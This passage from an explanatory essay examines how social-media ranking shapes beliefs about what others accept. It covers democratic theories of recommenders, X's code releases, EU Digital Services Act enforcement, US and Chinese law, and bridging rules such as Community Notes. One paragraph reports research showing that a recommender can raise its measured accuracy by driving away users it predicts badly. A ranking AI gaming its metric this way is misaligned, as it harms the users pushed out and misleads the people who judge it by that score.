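| Liberal | Calibration | 0.37 | Two articles on the rule, eighteen on other subjects |
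| Participatory | Representation | 0 | Nothing |
| Deliberative | Representation | 0.22 | Five articles for the rule, five against |
| Critical | Representation | 0.83 | Two for, eight against |

The same feed is perfect under one theory of democracy and badly wrong under another, so calling it good or bad for democracy means little without naming the theory. Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider none of the four theories inherently better and leave the choice to each media company. This discretion is easier to accept for a newspaper with several competitors than for a platform that carries much of a country's political debate.

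The theories also differ on tone. Vrijenhoek and colleagues propose that a deliberative recommender should favour calm, impartial writing and a critical one should favour emotional, provocative writing. The extra anger that Milli and colleagues found in Twitter's feed is therefore a fault on the deliberative view, but on the critical view, whether it is a fault depends on who is angry and about what. Helberger suggests that even a feed of like-minded posts could help experts deepen their knowledge, or give members of a marginalised group the confidence to speak out.

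The participatory score has a weakness that matters for norms: it compares the feed with the available articles, but under the theory, a feed should reflect the real political world. If only a fifth of the school's parents support the rule and its supporters write most of the articles, the feed that scores 0 misrepresents the parents' views. The critical feed, with two articles for the rule and eight against, would match those views exactly.

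Balance across a whole site is not enough for deliberation either. A site could send half the town only articles for the rule and the other half only articles against it, and the total would be even. Vrijenhoek and colleagues' formula would catch this because it scores each user's feed before averaging. A separate measure, "fragmentation", tracks how much the stories shown differ between users. Liberal theory tolerates a high score, while the other three call for a low one.

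### Clicks as the public's verdict

Platforms can answer all four theories by saying that people click on what they want and the feed gives it to them. On this view, clicks are a kind of continuous vote. The circularity objection is that the system helps produce the votes it counts. People's clicks depend on what they see and what they like, and earlier rankings determined much of what they see and may have influenced what they like. A company that cites clicks to justify its ranking is therefore relying on evidence that its earlier rankings helped produce.

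Vrijenhoek and colleagues mention a technical form of this problem, "confounding bias", which arises when an algorithm models behaviour that it also influences. Judging a system by engagement could be badly misleading. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the system that scored highest on engagement served users' initial preferences poorly.

A ranked feed can also change whose reactions it learns from. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out that an algorithm that predicts some groups badly can improve its results by driving those people away. Suppose a system correctly predicts 90 per cent of the reactions of 60 conventional users and 60 per cent of those of 40 unusual users, or 78 per cent overall. If the half of the unusual users who like the feed least leave, their reactions no longer count and the overall figure rises to 82.5 per cent, even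 though the system predicts nobody better than before.

A platform chooses what its users see, records their choices and decides what those choices mean. In an election, rival parties compete to persuade voters, and none of them counts the votes alone. This difference matters because influence alone doesn't discredit a measure of what people want. Parents, schools and newspapers all shape people's preferences, and elections aren't worthless just because campaigns help form voters' opinions.

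How serious the circularity is depends on whether feeds change only what people click or also what they like. The effect on clicks is strong. In the YouTube-style experiments by Liu and colleagues, slanted menus influenced viewing at least as much as taste did. There is less evidence that feeds change tastes, since opinions in those experiments hardly moved and the shifts on X were modest. Platforms could test this by giving similar groups different feeds for several months and then offering everyone the same menu. If the groups chose alike, their clicks would reflect preferences that the feeds had not created.

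### What no click can express

Even if feeds never changed anyone's tastes, clicks could be a poor guide to what people value. In *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) distinguish people's revealed preferences from their considered ones. Revealed preferences are the choices people make among the options they notice, while considered preferences, they think, require enough self-control as well as reflection. Many users complain about outrage online but still react to it. They may be acting on impulse, underestimating how much it harms them over time, or seeing no better options.

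Lazar and colleagues also raise a problem that self-control would not solve. Someone may want a public sphere that supports democratic debate, but they can't express that wish through any single click. The mother can click on a quarrel or scroll past it, but neither action shows what kind of debate she wants her town to have.

Her choice also harms other people. Suppose that reading a quarrel gives her one unit of enjoyment but does three units of damage to the town's debate, spread evenly over its 1,000 residents. Her own share of the damage is 0.003 units, so even a well-informed person with perfect self-control would click. If all 1,000 residents do the same, each gains one unit and loses three. A system trained on their behaviour would count their clicks as a preference for more quarrels, though everyone would be better off without the quarrels.

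### The charge of paternalism

If a feed overrides clicks, somebody has to guess what people would want on reflection, and that guess may closely match the guesser's own tastes. Helberger notes that personalised news answered an old liberal complaint that media patronised their audiences. On the liberal view, people should decide how to spend their own time and mental energy, and expecting everyone to keep up with politics demands too much. The objection has some force, because editors have excluded popular opinions on immigration and crime.

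But a company that ranks by clicks still exercises judgement, because someone has to choose the weights. Liberal theory also doesn't justify every ranking that follows behaviour. Helberger points out that it is incompatible with systems that nudge people against their will, misread their signals or concentrate power over opinion in a few companies.

How a platform intervenes also matters. Helberger's participatory recommender might suggest some political news to a reader who spends hours on celebrity news, and she acknowledges that the line between educating and manipulating people is fine. A labelled suggestion that the reader can switch off seems easier to defend than secretly ranking celebrity news lower.

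Lazar and colleagues propose letting users describe their goals in ordinary language to a recommender built on a language model, then inspect and correct what it has inferred about them. This avoids much of the paternalism because users state their considered preferences themselves. It may not reach many people, since only a small minority use the controls platforms already offer. It is also no way to decide what a shared debate should be like, because one user's settings do not affect what her neighbours see. That decision has to be collective, which is one argument for citizens' forums.

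### What happened to beliefs in three-post feeds

Asking users what they think of a feed may not reveal their considered preferences either. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen reported an experiment on this at a cognitive science conference (2024) and again at CHI, a human–computer interaction conference, in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026).

In the first stage, 497 Americans voted posts up or down, or passed, on six topics with twelve short posts each. Three topics were forecasts with answers that nobody yet knew, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. The other three were questions of value or policy, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. In the second stage, 995 other people, half of them liberal and half conservative, rated their belief on each topic from 0 to 100, read three posts and rated it again.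 The researchers had randomly assigned them to one of five feeds:

- **Random:** any three posts on the topic.
- **Plain engagement:** the posts with the most votes, up or down.
- **Personalised engagement:** the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
- **Bridging:** the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- **Intelligence:** posts that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side passed over, in the hope of supplying facts the reader had missed.

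To compare the feeds, Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each and calculated how often a group from one feed did better than a group from another. A group did better on the value questions if its spread of opinion shrank more or grew less, and on the forecasts if its accuracy improved more. In the table, a figure above 50 per cent means that groups from the new ranking named at the top of the column did better more often than not.

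| Compared with | Bridging: more agreement | Intelligence: more accurate group average | Intelligence: more accurate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Plain engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Random posts | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| The other new ranking | 33% | 57% | 59% |

The personalised engagement feed did worst on average on all three measures, leaving people more divided and less accurate than any other feed. Yet its readers rated their posts as more insightful than readers of the other feeds rated theirs, and gave them more upvotes and fewer downvotes. A platform that trained on votes, or even on a survey question about insight, would have picked the feed that misled people most. Those readers did not know how the feed had affected their accuracy, and they would have needed to know that to form a considered preference.

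Plain engagement ranking beat the intelligence feed on accuracy by a wide margin, so the results are not evidence against engagement ranking in general. However, readers of the plain engagement feed found its posts less civil and more emotional than readers of any other feed did. In University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, Burton says that the intelligence algorithm improved factual judgements compared with engagement-based ranking, but this is true only of the comparison with personalised engagement ranking. The worst feed differed from the others in choosing posts by the approval of the reader's own side, which a feed trained mainly on replies might not do.

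The evidence is also weaker than 10,000 simulated groups per feed might suggest, because the groups were drawn from only about 200 readers per feed and so overlapped heavily. Within the plain engagement feed and within the bridging feed, everyone saw the same three posts on a topic, so one unusually persuasive post could have decided a comparison. The effects also varied considerably by topic. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), Lorenz-Spreen calls the algorithms "highly simplified" and warns that a better feed has little value if users leave the platform.

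Agreement doesn't show that a group has deliberated well. Burton and colleagues note that on a factual question, a group with diverse beliefs can still reach an accurate average, while a united group can be wrong. On a question of value, a critical theorist might not want opinions to converge at all. If they do converge, it may be because people found a good argument or because they followed the crowd, and it is impossible to tell which from the spread of answers.

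### What people think social media does to democracy

Researchers can use large surveys to ask people directly about the public sphere, which they cannot do with click data. Fagan (2026), in *Across the Globe, People Increasingly Say Social Media Is Harming Democracy*, reports on a 37-country study by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which interviewed 42,151 people outside the United States. Most people thought social media leads to manipulation and division, but most also said it informs people and gives them a voice in politics.

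In the United States, 64 per cent said social media was harming their democracy. AsiaOne's *Social media harms democracy by spreading rumours, survey shows* (2026) reports that the share who consider it bad for democracy had risen in 16 of the 26 countries with earlier data. In 2022, a median of 57 per cent across 19 advanced economies called it good for democracy and 35 per cent called it bad, according to PBS's *Social Media Seen as Mostly Good for Democracy Across Many Nations* (2022). People in richer countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom are more likely to see harm than people in Ghana, Kenya or Nigeria, possibly because social media added more where fewer people had a public voice before, but the survey does not test this.

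These answers are evidence of what people believe about social media, not of its effects. Respondents cannot observe how their country's politics would look without it, and they may be repeating what they have heard in the news. The answers also do not concern ranking in particular, since a chronological feed can also spread rumours or give someone a voice. People who distrust platforms do not necessarily want editors back in charge. About seven in ten Americans say social media companies have too much political power, and 55 per cent say the same of news outlets, as St. Aubin (2026) reports in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power*.

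The belief that algorithms direct everyone else's attention can damage debate even if it is mistaken. Lazar and colleagues warn that people who hold it may put disagreement down to manipulation rather than a sincere difference of opinion. A father who decides that his neighbour supports the school rule only because of X has little reason to listen to her argument or answer it.

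## Transparency and the legal limits on ranking

Someone who suspects that X changed a neighbour's mind has no way to check. They would have to know what the neighbour's feed contained, why the system chose those posts and whether the posts affected what she thinks. Companies and governments have proposed many kinds of disclosure, but most explain only how the system chooses posts.

### What a platform could disclose

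| What the platform provides | What an outsider could learn about norms |
|---|---|
| A plain explanation of the main parameters | That expected replies raise a post, but not which opinions benefit |
| Source code | Which signals the system can use, and whether anyone wrote a rule about a subject or viewpoint |
| Weights and the trained model | How the system would score posts for and against letting children walk to school, for a given user |
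| Training data | Whose reactions the system learned from, and which posts those people never saw |
| An independent audit | Whether the company's own account of its risks is accurate |
| Data on what users saw | How much of the feed condemns parents, compared with how much of what people post |
| Permission to run experiments | Whether a different ranking would change what users think other parents accept |

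Explaining recommendations to users probably does little to correct mistaken beliefs about norms. Geber and Stahel's labels on recommended posts had no detectable effect on such beliefs, while Lee and colleagues' figures on toxic Reddit accounts changed some of them. A platform that wanted to correct these beliefs might therefore do better to publish figures about its users than to explain its ranking formula.

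### X's releases as a test

When Twitter first published its code in 2023, Elon Musk said outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". X's 2026 releases are the best test of that promise, because no other large platform has published as much.

X's January release was far from complete. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun calls the code "redacted". X had left out the weights in the scoring formula "for security reasons". heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* adds that outsiders could not tell which interactions the model had learned from, or from what period. Musk had also promised the code for advertisements and an update every four weeks. PPC Land (2026) found no advertising code in the January release, and the accompanying guide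 dates the next update to 15 May, more than sixteen weeks later. X has since filled some of the gaps.

| Part of the system | Published during 2026 | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Finding, scoring and filtering posts; from May, also content classifiers and the placing of advertisements | Optimisations for running the system at full scale |
| Weights in the formula | From August | |
| Ranking model | A small version, from May | The full model that ranks real feeds |
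| Training data | Synthetic examples | The logs of what users did |

An outsider can now predict some changes in what the feed favours. With X's August weights, the friendly post about cycling to school from the first section (A) scores 0.057, and the attack on negligent parents (B) scores just below zero. If X doubled the reply weight from 5 to 10, A would rise to 0.107 and B to 0.147, so the attack would rank higher. An outsider doesn't know the predicted probabilities behind these scores, but can see which kinds of post attract more replies and could guess that those would gain.

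Suppose X keeps the same weights but retrains the model on new logs. If the mother's predicted chance of hiding post B falls from 0.004 to 0.002, B's score rises to 0.084 and it overtakes A. The published code and weights would be unchanged, so nobody outside X could have predicted the shift. Because X has removed most of its hand-written rules, many changes in what the feed favours are likely to come from retraining.

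Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the older code, which X last updated in September 2025 and still refers to in its help pages. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision backwards through about 615,000 lines until they found its source or reached something X had not released. They found thirteen such gaps. For example, the code listed 30 ranking weights but set them all to zero, because X supplies the real values elsewhere.

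Some of these gaps in the release hide decisions about what is acceptable. When X switches the feature on, its language model Grok attaches labels to each post, including "spam", "low quality" and "slop", which the release does not define. Whoever sets the standard for "low quality" influences which posts people see, but the code receives only the resulting label. Publishing the model would not fully solve this, because a language model may label the same post differently when an auditor runs it again.

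Grok can also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the system can record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it serves to each user. The totals across users would help researchers find out how far feeds differ from what people post.

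Published code can also be misleading. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in old code that the 2025 feed no longer used, including some for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who assumed that all the code was still in use could have accused X of following a policy it had dropped. Outsiders also cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

### What European law requires

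The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some disclosure. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission enforces them and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria, give reasons for the relative importance of each, and explain any options users have to change the parameters. X could truthfully write that its system predicts what people will do from their past behavior, but this would not tell a particular mother that the system predicts she will reply to posts about negligent parents.

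Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The mother could use this option to leave a feed built on her angry replies, but the effects that feed has already had on her might remain. In the 2023 trial by Gauthier and colleagues, long-standing users who left X's ranked feed hardly changed their opinions.

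**Articles 34 and 35** go beyond disclosure by requiring the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including how their recommendation systems contribute, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on "civic discourse", elections and fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. The law does not define civic discourse. A feed that misled people about what their neighbours accept could plausibly count as a risk to it, but the articles do not mention norms. Independent auditors must check each year whether each company has met these duties.

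Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommendation system works, and lets approved researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks. The detailed rules for researchers' requests took effect on 29 October 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. Bekavac and Mayer note that the article neither mentions nor excludes source code.

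Article 40 gives researchers access to data but no power to change anyone's feed. They could ask for the results of tests that a company has already run, and such tests can be large. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal review which found that TikTok had kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group, without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Records of what each group watched could show how much those changes altered people's feeds, but not what users came to believe about other people, unless TikTok had also surveyed those users.

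### Enforcement by December 2026

In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, fining X €120 million. The fine covered X's blue checkmark, which looked like proof of identity but was for sale, and failings in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned ranking, though poor access to data makes ranking harder to study. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July.

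X and Musk are still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US government applied to support them (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it has "a solid case" (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

The Commission is also investigating Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, although X had built it into the platform. In one report, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". In late 2025 and early 2026, users generated at least 23,000 such images with Grok. Grok also helps sort posts, so a risk report that leaves it out cannot assess the standards Grok applies to them.

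The case most relevant to ranking and norms is against TikTok. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission objected to long runs of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Regulators examined about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules because their concern was the harm from repetition. They want TikTok to rely on what users say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. The findings are not final, and TikTok calls them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

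Similar reasoning could apply to the mother's feed, since repetition convinced her too. But while the Commission could ask psychiatrists whether a run of videos about sadness harms people, it has no comparable experts on how many posts about negligent parents are too many.

The investigators also said they did not need TikTok's exact algorithm, because they had the company's internal documents and data and could test the feed. This suggests that regulators can detect a harmful pattern without the kind of code that X publishes.

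Meta faces several cases, but the latest developments have little to do with norms. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's promises about reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation decisions legally binding. Three days later, its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused the company of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) describes a July finding on addictive design that covers personalised recommendations.

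The Commission has raised civic discourse mainly when opening cases. When it opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, it questioned the company's policy of recommending less political content. In December 2024 it opened a case against TikTok over risks to elections. The findings described above do not settle either issue.

The companies' risk reports may not settle these questions either. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examined how TikTok's 2025 report assessed risks to well-being. TikTok accepts that its recommendations may narrow what people see, but it gives one set of ratings to all "online engagement" risks, which also include dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. It rates their severity as medium-high, their probability as likely, and the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium.

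TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is to space out similar videos that are each acceptable on their own. The report does not specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and the evidence for the final rating includes the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules. Isola points out that removals are not evidence about a safeguard for videos that TikTok leaves up. An assessment of civic discourse that counted deleted falsehoods would have the same flaw, since lawful and sincere posts can also give people a false idea of what others accept. A better assessment would compare what people saw with what people posted, and both with a survey of what people think.

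### Ranking as speech in the United States

An American version of Articles 34 and 35 would face a constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment may protect ranking as the platform's own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms could moderate posts, and sent both cases back to lower courts for fuller analysis. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their own standards to select and order posts (Brown, 2026, *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*).

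The Court did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A system trained on logs of clicks and replies nearly fits that description, though X's system also has weights that people chose and filters that enforce the company's policies.

Brown discusses an argument by West, Novelli and colleagues that recommending posts is not expression, because the software only predicts what will hold people's attention. Brown answers that what matters is what a company tries to predict, and why. An executive who promotes posts that appeal to both political sides, in order to reduce hostility, expresses a value. So does a newspaper editor who prints whatever readers find engaging because the editor thinks they deserve some fun after work.

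This reply is convincing about a system's target, which somebody chose, but less so about patterns the model learned from the logs. If X's model learned to promote attacks on negligent parents and nobody at X knew, it is hard to say what the company was expressing.

Treating recommendations as speech can also expose a company to liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what users post, but not for their own speech. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a child who died after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. A federal appeals court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own "first-party speech", so Section 230 did not block the claim. The ruling binds courts in only one part of the country, and the Supreme Court had declined to decide the issue a year earlier.

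Legal liability would not help much with a platform's effect on norms, because a court needs an injured person and proof of what caused the injury. If parents in a town misjudged each other's views, for example, it would be very hard to sue a platform over it.

Laws that require only disclosure can also fail in court. In 2024 another federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that would have made platforms report how they define contested categories such as hate speech.

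Brown does not want governments to choose platforms' ranking systems, because governments could abuse that power. Brown prefers using competition law or public grants to support a variety of forums with different algorithms.

### Officially approved values in China

China's Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations, in force since March 2022, include protections that resemble those in European law. Companies must tell users the basic principles of their algorithms and let them switch off personalised recommendations. Services that can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the authorities.

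But Article 6 requires companies to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", and Article 11 requires them to feature content that fits those values in prominent places such as home pages and lists of popular searches. In practice, the ruling party defines which values are mainstream, regardless of what most people think.

Suppose officials who controlled ranking decided that responsible parents always walk their children to school. Platforms would feature posts that agreed, and parents who disagreed might each think they were alone and stay silent, even if they were the majority. Their silence would make the official view look even more popular. Citizens who know that the authorities manage the rankings may discount them, but they still wouldn't learn what their neighbours think. Government control of ranking can therefore narrow what seems acceptable, even if a company complies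 fully with the transparency rules.

The European law doesn't name any values that feeds must promote, and it lists harm to free expression and media pluralism among the risks. Companies can also challenge the Commission in court, as X is doing. But a government could stretch the broad phrase "negative effects on civic discourse" to cover the growth of a movement it disliked. Rules about which opinions a feed should carry are easier to abuse in this way than rules about which signals it may use, such as the Commission's demand that TikTok rely less on viewing time.

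### Objections to disclosure

The case for transparency is that people cannot correct a distortion they cannot see or trace to its source. Bekavac and Mayer argue that tests can show that a feed is skewed, while code can help show whether the skew comes from the selection of candidate posts, the weights or a boost for paying accounts. The source also matters legally, because the laws that protect platforms from liability cover users' posts rather than the company's own design. A public record of changes would also help researchers, who had none to consult when Jigsaw retrained Perspective.

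Critics of disclosure worry that people will exploit what they learn. Anyone who reads that X's algorithm gives a reply ten times the weight of a like has a reason to write posts that provoke replies, so publishing the formula could make feeds angrier. But keeping the formula secret does not stop people from trying to exploit it. X left the weights out of its January release, and users still immediately began sharing advice on how to rank higher. Engadget found one post of this advice with more than 350,000 views. Thickstun said that nobody could draw such conclusions from the release, though, and guesses are less useful to a manipulator than exact numbers.

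The worry about manipulation is more serious for moderation, since a spammer who knows what a filter looks for can avoid it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, Twitter held back the training code for most of its policy classifiers in 2023 for this reason. The Commission keeps its methods for testing TikTok secret on similar grounds. A reasonable compromise is to show sensitive details only to regulators and approved researchers, and to publish results such as the share of views each kind of post receives. The public would learn more about norms from those figures than from the formula, and the figures would be less useful to manipulators.

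Privacy is another objection. A log of the posts someone lingered over can reveal their politics, health or sexuality, and Grok's political labels would make some of this explicit. But researchers can answer many questions about norms using only totals. To find out whether a feed exaggerates condemnation of parents, they can compare the share of posts that condemn parents with the share of views those posts receive, without identifying anyone. They need individual records to study how a feed changes one person over time, and secure access can reduce the privacy risk. Companies have also obstructed research in ways that privacy does not explain. PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* reports that burdensome procedures often left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data.

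Disclosure may also change nothing. Thickstun complains that X's releases create a "pretense" of transparency, and Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge the criticism that outsiders do the work of auditing while the company keeps the power to act. TikTok had identified some of the problems that the Commission now objects to in its own reports, but it kept recommending similar videos.

The Digital Services Act partly meets this objection by tying disclosure to a duty to reduce risks and the threat of a fine. TikTok's reports and internal documents became evidence against the company. But a regulator that finds a distorted feed also has to say what the company should do instead. In TikTok's case, the Commission could ask for more weight on users' stated wishes. For a debate about how children should get to school, it would need a ranking rule that serves people who disagree with each other.

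## Ranking rules designed for public debate

Researchers have proposed several ranking rules for people who disagree, and each answers a different worry about present feeds.

| Rule | What it does | Worry it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Favours posts that people on opposing sides both approve of | Engagement ranking promotes quarrels |
| Representative ranking | Makes room for comments that sizeable groups approve of | Popular opinions and biased filters crowd out other views |
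| Minimum reach | Guarantees every speaker some views | Early popularity decides who gets heard later |
| Societal objective functions | Lower posts that score badly on a measure from social science | Ranking targets ignore harm to democracy |
| User-chosen feeds | Let people pick their own ranking | One company sets the standard for everyone |

Any of these rules could also bury an opinion that is right but unpopular, as the opinions of most reform movements are at first. Suppose a few parents in the mother's town want to close the road outside the school to cars twice a day, so that children can walk there safely on their own. Suppose they are right, and in ten years almost everyone will agree. At present, 20 per cent of left-leaning residents and 4 per cent of right-leaning ones approve of their post, while 60 and 50 per cent respectively approve of a rival post that only asks drivers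 to slow down.

### Bridging

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) uses "bridging" for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. The simplest way to build it into a ranking is to reward "diverse approval". The system estimates what share of each group approves of a post, and scores the post by multiplying the shares or taking the lowest one. The table assumes two groups of equal size.

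| Post | Approval in each group | Average | Product | Lower share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side's favourite | 90%, 10% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Mildly liked by both | 50%, 45% | 0.475 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| "Slow down" | 60%, 50% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "Close the road" | 20%, 4% | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

Ranking by average approval puts one side's favourite above the post that both sides mildly like. Either form of bridging reverses that order, so a writer gains little by pleasing only one side.

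On average approval, "slow down" beats the reformers' "close the road" by less than 5 to 1, but when the two sides' approval shares are multiplied, it wins by more than 37 to 1. Part of that gap comes from the reformers' weak support on the right, but even if 12 per cent of each side approved of their proposal, the gap would be about 21 to 1, because multiplying two equal shares squares them. The squared rule that entrenched old norms in the earlier example used the same arithmetic. Bridging is less prone to a feedback loop, since it can use the share of viewers who approve instead of the number of past clicks, but it still gives established opinions a large advantage.

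Bridging can reward a minority that argues well. Ovadya and Thorburn stress that diverse approval requires a favourable reaction, not agreement, so a right-leaning resident could approve of a good post about closing the road and still vote against the plan. If the reformers added accident figures and raised their approval to 30 and 20 per cent, the average of the two rates would roughly double, while the product would rise more than sevenfold. The reformers would have a strong reason to address their opponents, but would get little reach until they won some over.

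A ranking rule that rewards approval from both sides of a divide makes it hard for a movement to gain ground when both sides share the prejudice it is fighting. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that hostility to a disadvantaged minority could itself unite left and right, and that conflict may sometimes drive social change. In 1836, Northern and Southern members of the US House of Representatives joined to set aside petitions against slavery without debating them. A rule that rewarded approval from both regions would have favoured that decision, and enslaved people would have had no say in the ratings.

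Bridging also had mixed results in the experiments described earlier. Only one of the two tone-based versions that Stray and colleagues tested clearly reduced polarization, and in the simulated networks a bridging feed made people underestimate how common heated posts were.

### How Community Notes works

Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, uses bridging on a large scale. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, set out a model that predicts each rating:

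predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is how generous rater u is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The term i_n is the note's own helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40. The model estimates the positions from which raters agree with each other, without being given labels for left or right.

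Suppose a post claims that kidnappings on the way to school have doubled. Note A says this is false and mocks conservative parents, while note B links to the police figures. Suppose also that μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and viewpoints are +1 on the left and −1 on the right. Nine in ten of note A's raters are on the left, and note B's raters are evenly split between left and right.

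| Note | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | All ratings | Viewpoint (f_n) | Own helpfulness (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% helpful | 10% helpful | 82% helpful | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 80% helpful | 70% helpful | 75% helpful | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A plain vote would choose note A. But the model attributes most of note A's success to the raters who happened to take part, and only note B passes.

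This scoring differs from multiplying approval rates. A note with 50 and 45 per cent approval would score 0.175 here, slightly below note A. The model corrects for an unbalanced crowd, and the threshold is so high that, in this example, even a note that everyone on one side found helpful would need 40 per cent of the other side to agree.

Bridging improved the choice of notes. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw notes chosen by the model were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Democrats found notes chosen by early versions of the model about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

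### Why Community Notes can favour consensus

The model pulls every note's score towards zero so that a few early ratings cannot get a bad note published. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that this works like giving each note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. On that estimate, note B would need 72 ratings to reach 0.40, while a better note, whose score would eventually settle at 0.60, would need only 18. Of almost 530,000 waiting notes that met the other main conditions, 33.7 per cent would pass if they received enough further ratings of the same quality. A correction that interests few people may therefore stay hidden even if nearly everybody who reads it finds it helpful.

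The model also measures disagreement along only one line. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found at least two. One runs from left to right, and they interpret the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that also divided raters least by trust, but only 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. Andreou and Sirivianos accept that some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. But a note that sceptics of public health agencies on both left and right find helpful has bridged a political divide, and the model does not reward it for doing so. The same problem would affect a debate about the school road if the real split were between cautious and relaxed parents, because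 a rule that bridges left and right would not bring those two groups together.

The way the system chooses its raters also pushes it towards consensus. In the 2022 version, the model gave notes provisional labels, then dropped raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66 per cent of the time. This test and a similar one for authors removed about half of all raters. In September 2022, the company also made the right to write notes depend on a record of agreeing with final outcomes.

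*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after that change. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and its remaining members moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it helpful fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The paper concludes that minority raters learned to anticipate the majority.

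The fall in correlation could also mean the system is working, because a system meant to reduce partisan voting should weaken that link. Elon Musk also took over Twitter in late October 2022, which may have changed who took part and what they rated. But someone who thinks the majority is wrong about a note still risks losing influence by rating it honestly, and early supporters of an unpopular cause would often be in that position. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, whether or not they match the majority's. In their tests, this also predicted new ratings better.

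### Room for sizeable groups

Bridging looks for comments that suit everyone. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that the displayed comments should together represent every sizeable group. It uses a condition from the theory of elections called "justified representation". If a platform shows k comments to n users, a group counts as sizeable when it has at least n ÷ k members who all approve of the same comment. Justified representation requires that at least one member of every such group approves of a displayed comment.

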